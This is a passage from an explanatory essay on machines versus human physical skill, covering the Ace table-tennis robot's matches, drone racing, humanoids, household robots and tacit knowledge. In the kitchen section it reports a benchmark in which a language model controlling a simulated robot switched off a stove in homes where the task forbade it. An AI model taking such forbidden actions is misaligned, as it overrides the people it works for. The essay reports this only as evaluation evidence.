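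The engineers then tried the best serves on the real robot and discarded any that failed. At first, they had simulated every serve with the same toss. When they varied the toss in simulation, far fewer serves failed on the robot, so Ace had more serves to choose from during matches.

### The matches

Ace's first official test was in April 2025, against five elite players and two professionals. According to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), the elite players had each played for more than ten years and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them. It lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and took only one game from them.

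Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. It returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians a second, or about 72 turns a second. Spin in table tennis can exceed 160 turns a second, so that result covers less than half the range.

In December 2025 Ace faced four new opponents. It beat two elite players and one professional, Taira, but lost to the other professional, Kazuhiro Yoshimura. It then played eight more professionals in best-of-three matches between February and April 2026.

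| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | External umpires | Ace's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | No | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | No | 75% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | No | 0% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | Yes | 33% |
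| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | Yes | 50% |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | Yes | 100% |

The matches without external umpires were internal assessments, though Sony AI reports that they followed the same rules. Excluding them changes the overall results little. With external umpires present, Ace won every match against two of the world's leading women and had mixed results against two men. The highest-ranked player it has beaten is Kihara, who was 26th in the women's rankings in April. Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist, was 31st at the time but had been fifth in 2017.

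Hirano asked afterwards whether anyone could beat the robot, though Ono had done so seven weeks earlier. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power might break through its defence. Her estimate for men looks generous, because Ace lost every match to Ono, who has never ranked above 296th, and most of its matches to Ryuzaki. But it played each player only a few times, so these win rates are rough.

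Some conditions favoured Ace. The professionals were facing it for the first time, whereas they would have known a human rival's style from earlier matches or video. The matches were also short, which gave them little time to adapt. Some games ended at 11–10 instead of continuing until one side led by two points, as international rules require. But Shiomi did worse when she returned three weeks after her first matches.

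Experience with Ace seems to help some players. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has won and lost against it, noticed that Ace returned complicated spin with complicated spin, but returned a plain serve with little spin plainly. Takenaka could attack the plain return and considered this the key to winning. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at finding an opponent's weaknesses and that his team is still developing this ability in Ace.

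Planning is thus one of Ace's weaker points. Peter Stone, chief scientist of the research division, distinguishes skill, the control of immediate movement, from tactics within a rally and strategy over a match. He says most of the learning went into skill, and that tactics and strategy still have room for improvement. The order in which Ace improved is poor evidence about whether movement or planning is harder for a machine, because the engineers chose to concentrate on movement. It therefore says little about whether Moravec's paradox holds within a single sport, where it might predict that planning is easy for the machine and movement hard.

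Ace has not yet shown that it can beat the world's best players. Stone said in April 2026 that some people were still better than Ace. People therefore probably still lead in table tennis, but by much less than in 2024.

### What changed between the rounds

Ace went from losing to both professionals to beating seven others in about a year. Its engineers changed almost every part of the system.

| Part | Change since April 2025 |
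|---|---|
| Policy | About twice as many weights (adjustable numbers in the network), for a total of 4.5 million |
| Critic | About eight times as many weights, for a total of 51.5 million |
| Choice of strokes | One network with nine strokes, in place of a bank of separate networks |
| Serves | A more efficient search, varied tosses, and mirrored versions for serving from either side |
| Practice shots | More shots from matches, including some by professionals |
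| Reward | A bonus for getting into position early |
| Motors | More powerful motors for the first two joints |
| Weight | More than 4 kg less in the base |
| Ball detection | 8.5 milliseconds, down from about 10 |

Sony AI attributes the improvement mostly to retraining rather than redesign, and reports that the larger networks earned substantially more reward in simulation. But the new motors and lighter base also let the arm accelerate faster and put more spin on the ball. Because so many things changed at once, the match results cannot show how much each change contributed.

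As Ace trained on faster shots, it had less time to react, so the new reward encouraged it to start moving earlier. This bonus depends on how dexterous the arm's position is when it hits the ball. It increases with the time between the bounce and the hit, and decreases with the distance the robot's base moves during that time. If Ace moves its base 10 centimetres after the bounce instead of 40, with everything else equal, the bonus is four times as large. The best plan is therefore to be nearly in place when the ball bounces.

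Hirano noticed this behaviour without being asked about the training. She said that wherever she hit the ball, Ace already seemed to be waiting there, and that it moved, stopped and only then played its stroke. This made its shots hard to predict, and she associated it with the strongest human players.

### Matching the skill or replacing it

John Billingsley, a retired engineering professor who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, was impressed by Ace but told O'Brien that its makers had used "sledgehammer techniques". He thought a person with two eyes would have little chance against its all-seeing vision.

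His complaint about fairness also suggests a deeper objection, that Ace has replaced the human skill with a different one. Much of a professional's skill lies in coping with human limits. Players have two eyes at one end of the table and react after a delay of nearly a quarter of a second, so they learn to read an opponent's movements and guess what is coming. Ace has twelve sensors around the court and a delay about a tenth as long, so it faces an easier version of the problem. It also needs its cameras around the table, whereas a human player can walk into an unfamiliar hall and start playing.

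The best reply is that table tennis is decided by points, and Ace wins them by playing the game. Michael Spranger, who heads Sony's AI division, said it would be very easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and shot it out too fast for anyone to return. His team instead tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete.

The measurements support Spranger. In the 2026 matches, Ace's shots were about as fast as the professionals'. Stone had said in April that Ace now hit the ball with as much force and spin as people do, but a comparison Sony AI published in June showed that it could not reproduce the professionals' highest spins. This is a weakness, but it also supports the argument that Ace has matched the skill, because a robot that produces less spin and no more speed than its opponents cannot be winning by brute force. Hirano thought Ace's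 great strength was consistency, since it made no mistakes in a steady rally.

However, Spranger's team limited Ace's body much more than its senses. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding about 210 milliseconds to Ace's latency, so that it reacted no faster than a person. If it still beat professionals, Billingsley's objection would be much weaker. If it played much worse, that would mean Ace had been using fast reactions where people rely on anticipation.

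The score seems the right standard for testing the asymmetry claim, because the claim does not require the machine to have two eyes or to get tired. Ace's cameras are then a condition to state alongside the result, which is that a machine has reached professional level on a court that engineers prepared for it.

But if this standard lets engineers design a new body and new sensors for each task, "machines can match any physical skill" means only that some machine can match each skill. It doesn't follow that any one machine could match a person, who can play table tennis, carry furniture and cook dinner. Ace is good evidence for the first claim, but hardly any evidence that a single machine could match a person's range of skills.

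### Drones with human pilots' equipment

Drone racing largely avoids the dispute about bodies, because the human and the program fly the same kind of aircraft. Human pilots stand beside the course and steer by video from a camera on the drone. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift used only an onboard camera and motion sensors. Like Ace, it learned in a simulation that its engineers had corrected with real-world data.

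Swift still had a lower latency than the pilots, about 40 milliseconds compared with 220, but its camera took a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single forward-facing camera, won a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former champions of the Drone Racing League. Machines can therefore beat champions at a fast physical task without sensors around the course.

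Drone racing doesn't settle the question for table tennis. A racing drone can fly nearly the same line on every lap, and its opponents rarely get in its way, whereas a table tennis player is always trying to hit the ball where the opponent will struggle to return it. Flying a drone by video is also an odd test of human physical skill, since the pilot moves only their hands.

### Robots with a more human shape

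Since June 2026, much of the news in robot table tennis has been about humanoids. In August, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The robot is 1.73 metres tall and has to keep its balance while it plays, so its body is much closer to a person's than Ace's is. Its eyesight is not much closer, because the humanoids saw the game entirely through ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

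Ping Luo, who led the University of Hong Kong's team at the games, told 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) that Ding was feeding the robot balls to keep the 20-exchange rally going, rather than competing with it. He was still surprised by how well the robot did, because her shots went much further to the left and right than those in its training, and it took long strides to reach them.

Two of these humanoids had already managed a rally of 77 shots, and Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) shows two robots reaching 142 at a trade fair in Shanghai in November. These rallies show good control, but they are weak evidence of competitive strength, because a player who wants to win tries to end the rally. Zhang's *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (2026) reports a competitive match between humanoids, the August final, in which a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy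 of Artificial Intelligence beat Luo's team 2–0. None of these results shows a humanoid playing close to Ace's level against people.

The winning team first developed its software for a robot arm on a rail. Moving it to a humanoid took only about ten days, although the team had to extend its control from an arm to the legs and trunk. At least part of what such a system learns is therefore not tied to one body, which suggests that a special-purpose machine like Ace has something in common with a more human-shaped player.

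A similar exhibition in tennis showed how much harder the game is when the robot has to move itself around the court. In Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), a humanoid robot traded forehands and backhands with Zheng, a former champion, until she hit a high, looping ball and the robot fell flat on its back. It got up within seconds.

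## Household work and the human hand

Housework remains the clearest case of a human lead in physical skill, partly because homes are full of objects that are hard to describe, such as crumpled shirts. A crumpled shirt can take countless shapes, and nobody has a short description of them. A table tennis ball, by contrast, always has the same size, weight and shape, so nine numbers are enough to describe its motion (three each for position, velocity and spin).

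### Folding one shirt

Folding a shirt from a pile of clean laundry takes about five steps.

| Step | Sensing | Force and movement | Likely error and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one shirt from the pile | See where one garment ends and the next begins | Pinch one garment and pull without dragging the rest | Two garments come up together; let one fall |
| Find the collar and turn the shirt the right way out | Recognise seams and openings in crumpled cloth | Reach inside a sleeve and draw it through | The sleeve bunches up; pull it back and try again |
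| Spread it flat | Notice creases and hidden layers | Pull opposite edges evenly | An edge folds under; lift it and lay it down again |
| Fold in the sleeves and sides | Judge where the fold lines should go | Move both hands together while keeping hold of the cloth | A corner slips; find it again |
| Fold it in half and stack it | Judge the height and edge of the stack | Support a floppy shape from below, then let go cleanly | The fold opens; redo it |

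People do much of their folding by feel, because their fingers can tell one layer of cloth from two. Most robots have to rely on vision instead. Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no single correct place to grip, and that a slight slip of one finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall. Folding is more forgiving than table tennis in one respect, because a dropped shirt stays where it lands, so the robot can try again.

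Some of these steps are much harder for robots than others. Rivière and Denain report that robots from Physical Intelligence, which develops general control software for robots, succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. They can fold a button-up shirt only if someone has already buttoned it. They take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, but about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out. Turning cloth the right way out therefore seems harder for them than folding it.

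### What fingertips feel

The best-known argument that robots will not soon catch up is about touch. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, makes it in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025).

He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, failing several times to pick up a match and fumbling as she turned one round.

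The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four kinds of receptor differ in whether they adapt quickly or slowly to pressure and whether they cover a small or a large patch of skin. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles measure stretch and tension, so the person can feel how hard they are pulling.

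Robot makers can already match some of these numbers, so the number of sensors is a smaller obstacle than their durability. According to Newman, some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robotic fingertip, but none has made sensors this small that survive heavy use. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company's latest humanoid also has touch sensors in its fingertips, along with cameras in its palms.

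Brooks thinks better sensors would not be enough, because researchers don't know how to represent what they measure. Systems that recognise speech, label images or write text learned from enormous datasets, but only after engineers had put the data into a helpful form. The engineers split sound into frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels next to each other, and cut text into common fragments. They could draw on long experience with telephones, cameras and writing, which all preserve what a distant person needs in order to hear, see or read. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore considers it an expensive mistake to train robots on video of human hands, as Figure and Tesla were doing.

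He also questions what the robots learn. Most learn a policy that goes directly from the latest sensor readings to the next movement. People often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, so a robot may need to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Three months later, test results contradicted part of Brooks's argument. He had cited fifteen "Robot Olympics" challenges devised by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old can do. Holson had chosen tasks that he thought were beyond current methods because they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), robots with cameras and simple pincers spread peanut butter, turned a key in a lock, and turned a sock inside out. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints Holson's concession that he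 "was wrong on all those counts".

The tests show that robots can do these tasks without touch, but with an average success rate of only 52%. The match experiment fits this result better than it fits Brooks's conclusion, because the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. She lost speed and reliability, which robots also lack. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so her handicap was milder than a robot's.

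### Grippers and fingers

Engineers developed the two-fingered gripper in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. They have also built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none is strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, which are the separate ways its joints can bend, and Newman notes that some robot hands have as many as 27. The difficulty is combining this flexibility with human strength, sensitivity and reliability in something the size of a hand.

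A robot's hand can make a task impossible, however good the software is. The hardest laundry challenge on Holson's list was to turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up. Physical Intelligence did not attempt it because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The gripper also couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules prohibited. These are limits of one design, and the company planned to fix the sleeve problem in its next version.

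One comparison suggests that hardware accounts for a good part of the remaining gap. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a type of robot arm for which it had no laundry training data. According to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, the developers found that it performed comparably to people with hundreds of hours of experience operating robots by remote control. If skilled people do no better with the same equipment, better control software alone may not bring the robot up to the level of a person using their own hands. However, remote operators are also handicapped by usually having little or no sense of what the robot is touching.

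### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots also have much less training data than language models do. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates the difference by converting training data into time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. As a rough check, someone who reads 240 words a minute without stopping would read 126 million words in a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the amount of text used to train a large language model.

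Training a robot requires video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest dataset of this kind that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of experience, which many robots and operators had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting a dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years.

This is a good measure of the gap between the two datasets, but it doesn't predict well how long closing the gap will take. The total amount of robot data would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five if it grew tenfold every year. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg himself expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, and asks when that will happen.

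One response is to collect more data from robots. Much of it comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task again and again. This is slow, but what one robot learns can help another. Companies therefore train robot foundation models, which learn from many robots and tasks before engineers adapt them to a particular job. Rivière and Denain cite a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The institute's foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

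Variety in training data seems to matter at least as much as quantity. Only about 400 hours of the training data for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model came from the mobile robots used in its 2025 tests, yet the model followed instructions in unfamiliar situations 94% of the time. That figure fell to 33% without the data from stationary robots in many other homes, but only to 80% without images and text from the web. In the Robot Olympics, a model that had learned from images and text but not from other robots failed every task.

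Another possible source is video of people. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but Goldberg notes that researchers cannot yet recover precise 3D finger movements from a flat image. Figure is betting that robots can learn from human recordings anyway. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the company's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. By September 2026, according to 腾讯科技, Figure's dataset, Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or about 2,100 years per year. At that rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years' worth in about 48 years, although recordings of people do not include a robot's motor commands.

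The recordings appear to help. Figure's 56% score in unfamiliar homes came from a model first trained on Index, whereas a model trained only on data from the specific tasks scored 9%. This is good evidence that human video is precise enough to teach a robot something useful. It doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of preparation, because the weaker model started from random settings. A model that started from a network that could already process images and language, as Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did, would have been a harder comparison.

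Simulation can produce almost unlimited data, and it works well for movements such as walking. Figure trained its robot's balance and whole-body movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Handling objects is harder to simulate because friction, pressure and slight bending affect the result throughout the movement. A robot folding a shirt touches the cloth nearly all the time, while Ace's racket touches the ball only for an instant. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

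Goldberg proposes combining learning with classical engineering. Engineers have methods based on geometry and physics for planning an arm's path or filtering noise from its sensor readings, and engineers can test each part separately. These methods can make a robot reliable enough to sell, and its daily work then produces more data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years' worth of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Its machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out.

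Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but the parcel machines are good evidence that it works for a narrow job. It is less clear whether it leads to housework, because data from 22 years of sorting parcels include very little about handling shirts. He hopes that companies can move gradually from one skill to similar ones, but The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on engineering or on more data.

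### Measured results

Four sets of results from real robots show how much success depends on the variety of the work. The companies measured all four themselves.

| System | Task | Trials | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | More than 850 | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Not stated | 95% | About a fifth of human speed on simple items such as towels |
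| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Robot Olympics tasks | Not stated | 52% on average | About a fifth of human speed when using a key |
| Figure's Helix 2.5, September 2026 | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 420 | 56% | More than five minutes for four towels |

DYNA Robotics' machine has the best record, but it folds the most uniform items. Its speed is hard to interpret, since 850 napkins in 24 hours is only about one every 100 seconds, which suggests an elaborate fold or a slow human benchmark. The company's commercial record is more persuasive. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and that 99% met the required quality. But towels and napkins are much simpler to fold than a family's laundry.

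Figure's test bears more directly on whether a robot can work in an ordinary home. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials and that the evaluation was blind. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. The margin of error would be about five percentage points if the trials were independent, but trials in the same home are probably alike, so the true margin is wider.

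The robot had already learned all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new to it. This may partly explain why, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. That seems too harsh, because a robot that can make an unfamiliar bed in an unfamiliar room has generalised in a useful way. Yet a person who moves house can also do chores that they have not been shown hundreds of times. Salvador concludes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and dependable housework.

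Most of the evidence on household work by Google's robots comes from demonstrations, which give no failure rate. Rivière and Denain describe Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 model plugging in and removing power, USB and network cables, and a Google DeepMind robot that took about four times as long as a person to lace shoes. Figure has also filmed a robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the cycle. It took roughly 40% longer than a person and handled glasses, bowls and plates, but no cutlery.

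### Unfamiliar kitchens

Outsiders can check results more easily in simulation, because they can run the same test again. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens in which researchers compare control methods. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports a re-test of one method by RoboCasa's maintainer, who ran 50 tasks 30 times each. The simulated robot succeeded in 354 of the 1,500 attempts, or 23.6%. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at moving an object from the sink to the counter, four of 30 at closing a blender lid, four of 30 at turning off a stove, and none at fetching toasted bread.

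*RoboCasa365* (2026) describes failures by another model that help explain such scores. The robot dropped a bowl just before reaching the microwave, or left it on the edge, and it turned on the wrong burner. It picked up a pan but did not reliably tip the food onto a plate, a quick movement that few of its other training tasks involved. Some of these are problems of dexterity, but choosing the wrong burner is a mistake of perception or reasoning.

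Newman lists context as a separate obstacle. A household robot has to know where people keep things, what they want done, and what to leave alone. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested this by having Gemma, one of Google's language models, control a simulated robot in several homes. Gemma completed 42.0% of 174 combinations of task and home, compared with a success rate of 60.3% on the corresponding tasks in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where a resident was cooking, it switched off the stove, which the task prohibited. A scripted program completed all 174, so the tasks were feasible, and the failures were not due to limited dexterity.

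More capable language models have trouble with robots too. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on 84 tasks with many types of robot, giving them camera views, robot tools and extra computing resources. The best, OpenAI's Astra, completed 16 tasks, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 13. Together, the five completed only 21 different tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is little doubt that overall performance was low.

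### Long jobs

Clearing up a kitchen involves many small actions, and errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The large consumer market that Rivière and Denain foresee depends on reliability above 90%.

A robot can reach that level without becoming more precise if it detects and corrects its mistakes. Correcting five errors out of six would raise the success rate per step from 97% to 99.5%. Figure's robot has shown some ability to do this. 智东西 reports that the robot failed to grasp the last item in a room, changed its angle and tried again. But some errors can't be undone, such as breaking a glass or burning food.

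Long jobs also require the robot to remember what it has done. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. A month later, its π0.7 model still couldn't carry out a complex job from one general command. Sergey Levine, a co-founder, said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* that a person couldn't just ask it for toast but could talk it through the steps. In an early test with an air fryer, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving the wording of the instructions.

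For now, companies use people to step in when robots fail. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot at a commercial laundry that worked on its own 92% of the time. At that rate, it would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A business can pay someone to watch several such robots remotely, but many families would be less comfortable with a stranger looking around their bedroom.

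Companies make robots more reliable mainly through repetition. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company's partners train a model on recorded demonstrations, test it on the robot, then record more demonstrations of whatever went wrong. This worked for inside-out clothes and for ingredients that fell out of a scoop. One company trained a robot in only four days to smooth the edges of small parts. This process makes individual jobs much cheaper to automate, but a household robot must handle unfamiliar objects, such as a new kind of saucepan, without days of retraining.

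### What money can buy

Computers became cheap partly because engineers could keep shrinking their components, but a robot that lifts a laundry basket has to stay large and strong enough to lift it. In a talk that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, Brooks suggested that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to a quarter. That would bring Figure's $130,000 humanoid down to $32,500, still well above the $20,000 that Rivière and Denain think many households would pay.

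Other humanoids already cost less than that. The Chinese company Unitree sells one for $13,500, so the price of a humanoid body is no longer the main obstacle. But when a robot of this type watered plants in a demonstration, it poured water on the leaves and the floor, and customers still cannot buy a cheap robot that does the work properly.

Collecting data is also largely a matter of money and time, as Figure's spending shows. But nobody yet knows how to make touch sensors and hands that combine human sensitivity and strength with a long working life. More money would pay for more attempts but can't guarantee an invention by a given date. This uncertainty explains much of the disagreement about timing. Scientific American contrasts two forecasts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from a solution. Brooks wrote that September that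 even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from their first profitable use.

None of these obstacles has turned out to be a limit in principle. Brooks and Goldberg both criticise current methods and schedules, but neither argues that a dexterous machine is impossible. People can fold shirts well by the age of twenty, so the skill itself does not require 100,000 years of data. People inherit a head start in the design of their hands and brains, but engineers can give a machine a good design too.

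Skin's ability to repair itself is probably the strongest candidate for a lasting human advantage. A rubber fingertip full of tiny sensors wears out, and no robot maker can yet build a hand that stays sensitive through decades of work. But a fingertip does not need to last that long if the robot's owner can easily replace it, and durability would then be a question of cost.

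## Riding a bicycle: skill that cannot be put into rules

If some physical skills were beyond machines for a deeper reason, better skin, hands and data would not be enough. One argument that they are is that people can do things they cannot explain, while a programmer has to give a computer explicit instructions. If nobody can write down how to do something, it seems that no computer can do it. If this argument is right, machines cannot catch up with humans in those skills even in principle, and the asymmetry claim is false.

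Riding a bicycle became the standard example of tacit knowledge after Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, discussed it in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. Polanyi later summed up the idea of tacit knowledge by saying that people know more than they can tell.

### The rule that riders obey

A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and cornering tips it back towards the left. How tight the curve has to be depends on the speed and the lean. In a steady turn, its radius is

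r = v²/(g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle between the bicycle and the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rule comes from balancing two effects. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, in proportion to g sin θ, while cornering tips it upright, in proportion to (v²/r) cos θ. The two cancel when v²/r equals g tan θ.

For a lean of 5 degrees, g tan θ is about 0.86. At 3 metres a second, or about 11 kilometres an hour, the radius of the curve is 9/0.86, or about 10.5 metres. At 6 metres a second, it is 36/0.86, or about 42 metres. A rider who goes twice as fast with the same lean therefore has to follow a curve with four times the radius.

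Children manage this without having heard of a tangent. Polanyi argued that teaching them the formula would not help, because nobody can do the calculation while riding and the formula leaves out other things that matter in practice. For instance, it describes a steady turn but not how to get into one. Most riders don't know that they begin a right turn by steering slightly left, which makes the bicycle lean right.

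The rider also has very little time to correct a lean. Suppose the rider and bicycle are a single weight at a height h above the ground, initially leaning by one degree. If nobody steers, the lean after t seconds is roughly cosh(t√(g/h)) degrees. With h at one metre, the lean reaches 5 degrees in about 0.7 seconds.

Even a rule that needs no arithmetic may be of little use. In 2015 the engineer Destin Sandlin filmed himself trying to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turned left when he turned the handlebars right. He understood what he had to do, but needed about eight months of practice to do it.

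### Dreyfus on coping without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, built observations like these into an argument against the AI of his day, which mostly consisted of programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that such programs could not reproduce human intelligence. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026), his reason was that they had no basis in experience.

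Dreyfus took much of his account of skill from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this account, a skilled person responds directly to a situation, without first building a mental description of the world and working out what to do. People lean in to see a detail, or tilt their heads to locate a sound, without deciding to. As they get better at something, they notice finer differences in the situation, which lets them respond more precisely, and those responses reveal still more. The skill consists of this continual adjustment between a body and its surroundings, so experts can't state the rules behind it, because they aren't using any.

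Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described the stages by which people get to that point, which Rousse and Scapini (2026) summarise in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. Novices follow rules about features that anyone can recognise, as when a new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs. Advanced beginners start to pick up patterns, such as the sound of an overworked engine. Competent performers choose a plan, which determines which details matter. Proficient performers see the situation the right way without working it out, but still think about what to do. Experts in a familiar situation just act and, in the brothers' words, "do what normally works". An experienced nurse, for example, may notice from a patient's colour or breathing that something is wrong before the monitors show it.

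Psychologists and other philosophers dispute this picture. Fernand Gobet argues that experts use a large store of learned patterns to guide a selective search through possible next steps, and that the Dreyfus brothers badly underestimate the role of this analysis. Anders Ericsson stressed effortful practice aimed at particular weaknesses. Rousse and Scapini reply that experts do step back and practise deliberately when they want to improve, so Ericsson's findings fit the model. Gobet's objection is harder to accommodate, because a programmer can give a computer both stored patterns and search.

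But even if Dreyfus was right about people, the argument against machines has a gap, because a machine may be able to match a person's performance without producing it the same way. The Earth does not calculate its orbit, yet a computer can predict the orbit very well by calculating it. Likewise, a machine may balance a bicycle by following a rule even if a human rider follows none.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

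Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (*New Scientist*, quoted in Kiesling's 2010 *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins insists on separating relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. The three differ in what prevents people from making the knowledge explicit, and so in what they imply for machines.

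| Kind | What keeps it tacit | Example | Implication for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has made the effort to describe it, or someone is keeping it secret | A laboratory's unwritten trick for handling an instrument | A machine can use it once someone writes it down |
| Somatic | Human bodies and brains cannot use the rules, even if someone states them | Balancing on a bicycle | A machine with a suitable body and enough speed can use the rules |
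| Collective | People acquire it by living in a society | Judging who will give way in local traffic | A machine would have to take part in the society |

Balancing on a bicycle is also the example of somatic knowledge in Chicago Reference's description of the book. Collins argues that the physics of balancing is known, but people cannot compute fast enough to use it. In a 2007 article, *Bicycling on the Moon*, he explained that a bicycle falls more slowly where gravity is weaker, so the rider has more time to consult the rules. The Moon would not help much, because the fall from one degree to five would still take only 1.8 seconds. On an asteroid with a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, it would take more than a minute, and a rider might manage to balance using a pocket calculator.

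A fast computer has the same advantage on Earth. A controller that issues 1,000 commands a second, like that of the table tennis robot Ace, could make about 700 corrections in the 0.7 seconds the bicycle takes to reach 5 degrees. The skill is therefore tacit for people partly because they are slow. Somatic tacit knowledge thus does not support the idea that machines can never match a bodily skill, and it suggests why they might surpass people at some.

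Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects Collins's explanation. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox effortlessly in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the blade's depth, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depended on the earlier angle. Cheng concludes that the obstacle is the form of the rules rather than their number, because no list of separate if-then rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another.

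This may well be true of lists, but not of mathematics. Equations routinely describe quantities that depend on one another, as the bicycle rule does for speed, lean and radius. A computer can also follow a continuous change closely by calculating it in very small steps. Even if Cheng is right about human-readable rules, this does not count against machines, since Cheng believes robots can acquire such skills through practice.

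### Machines that ride, and machines that learn

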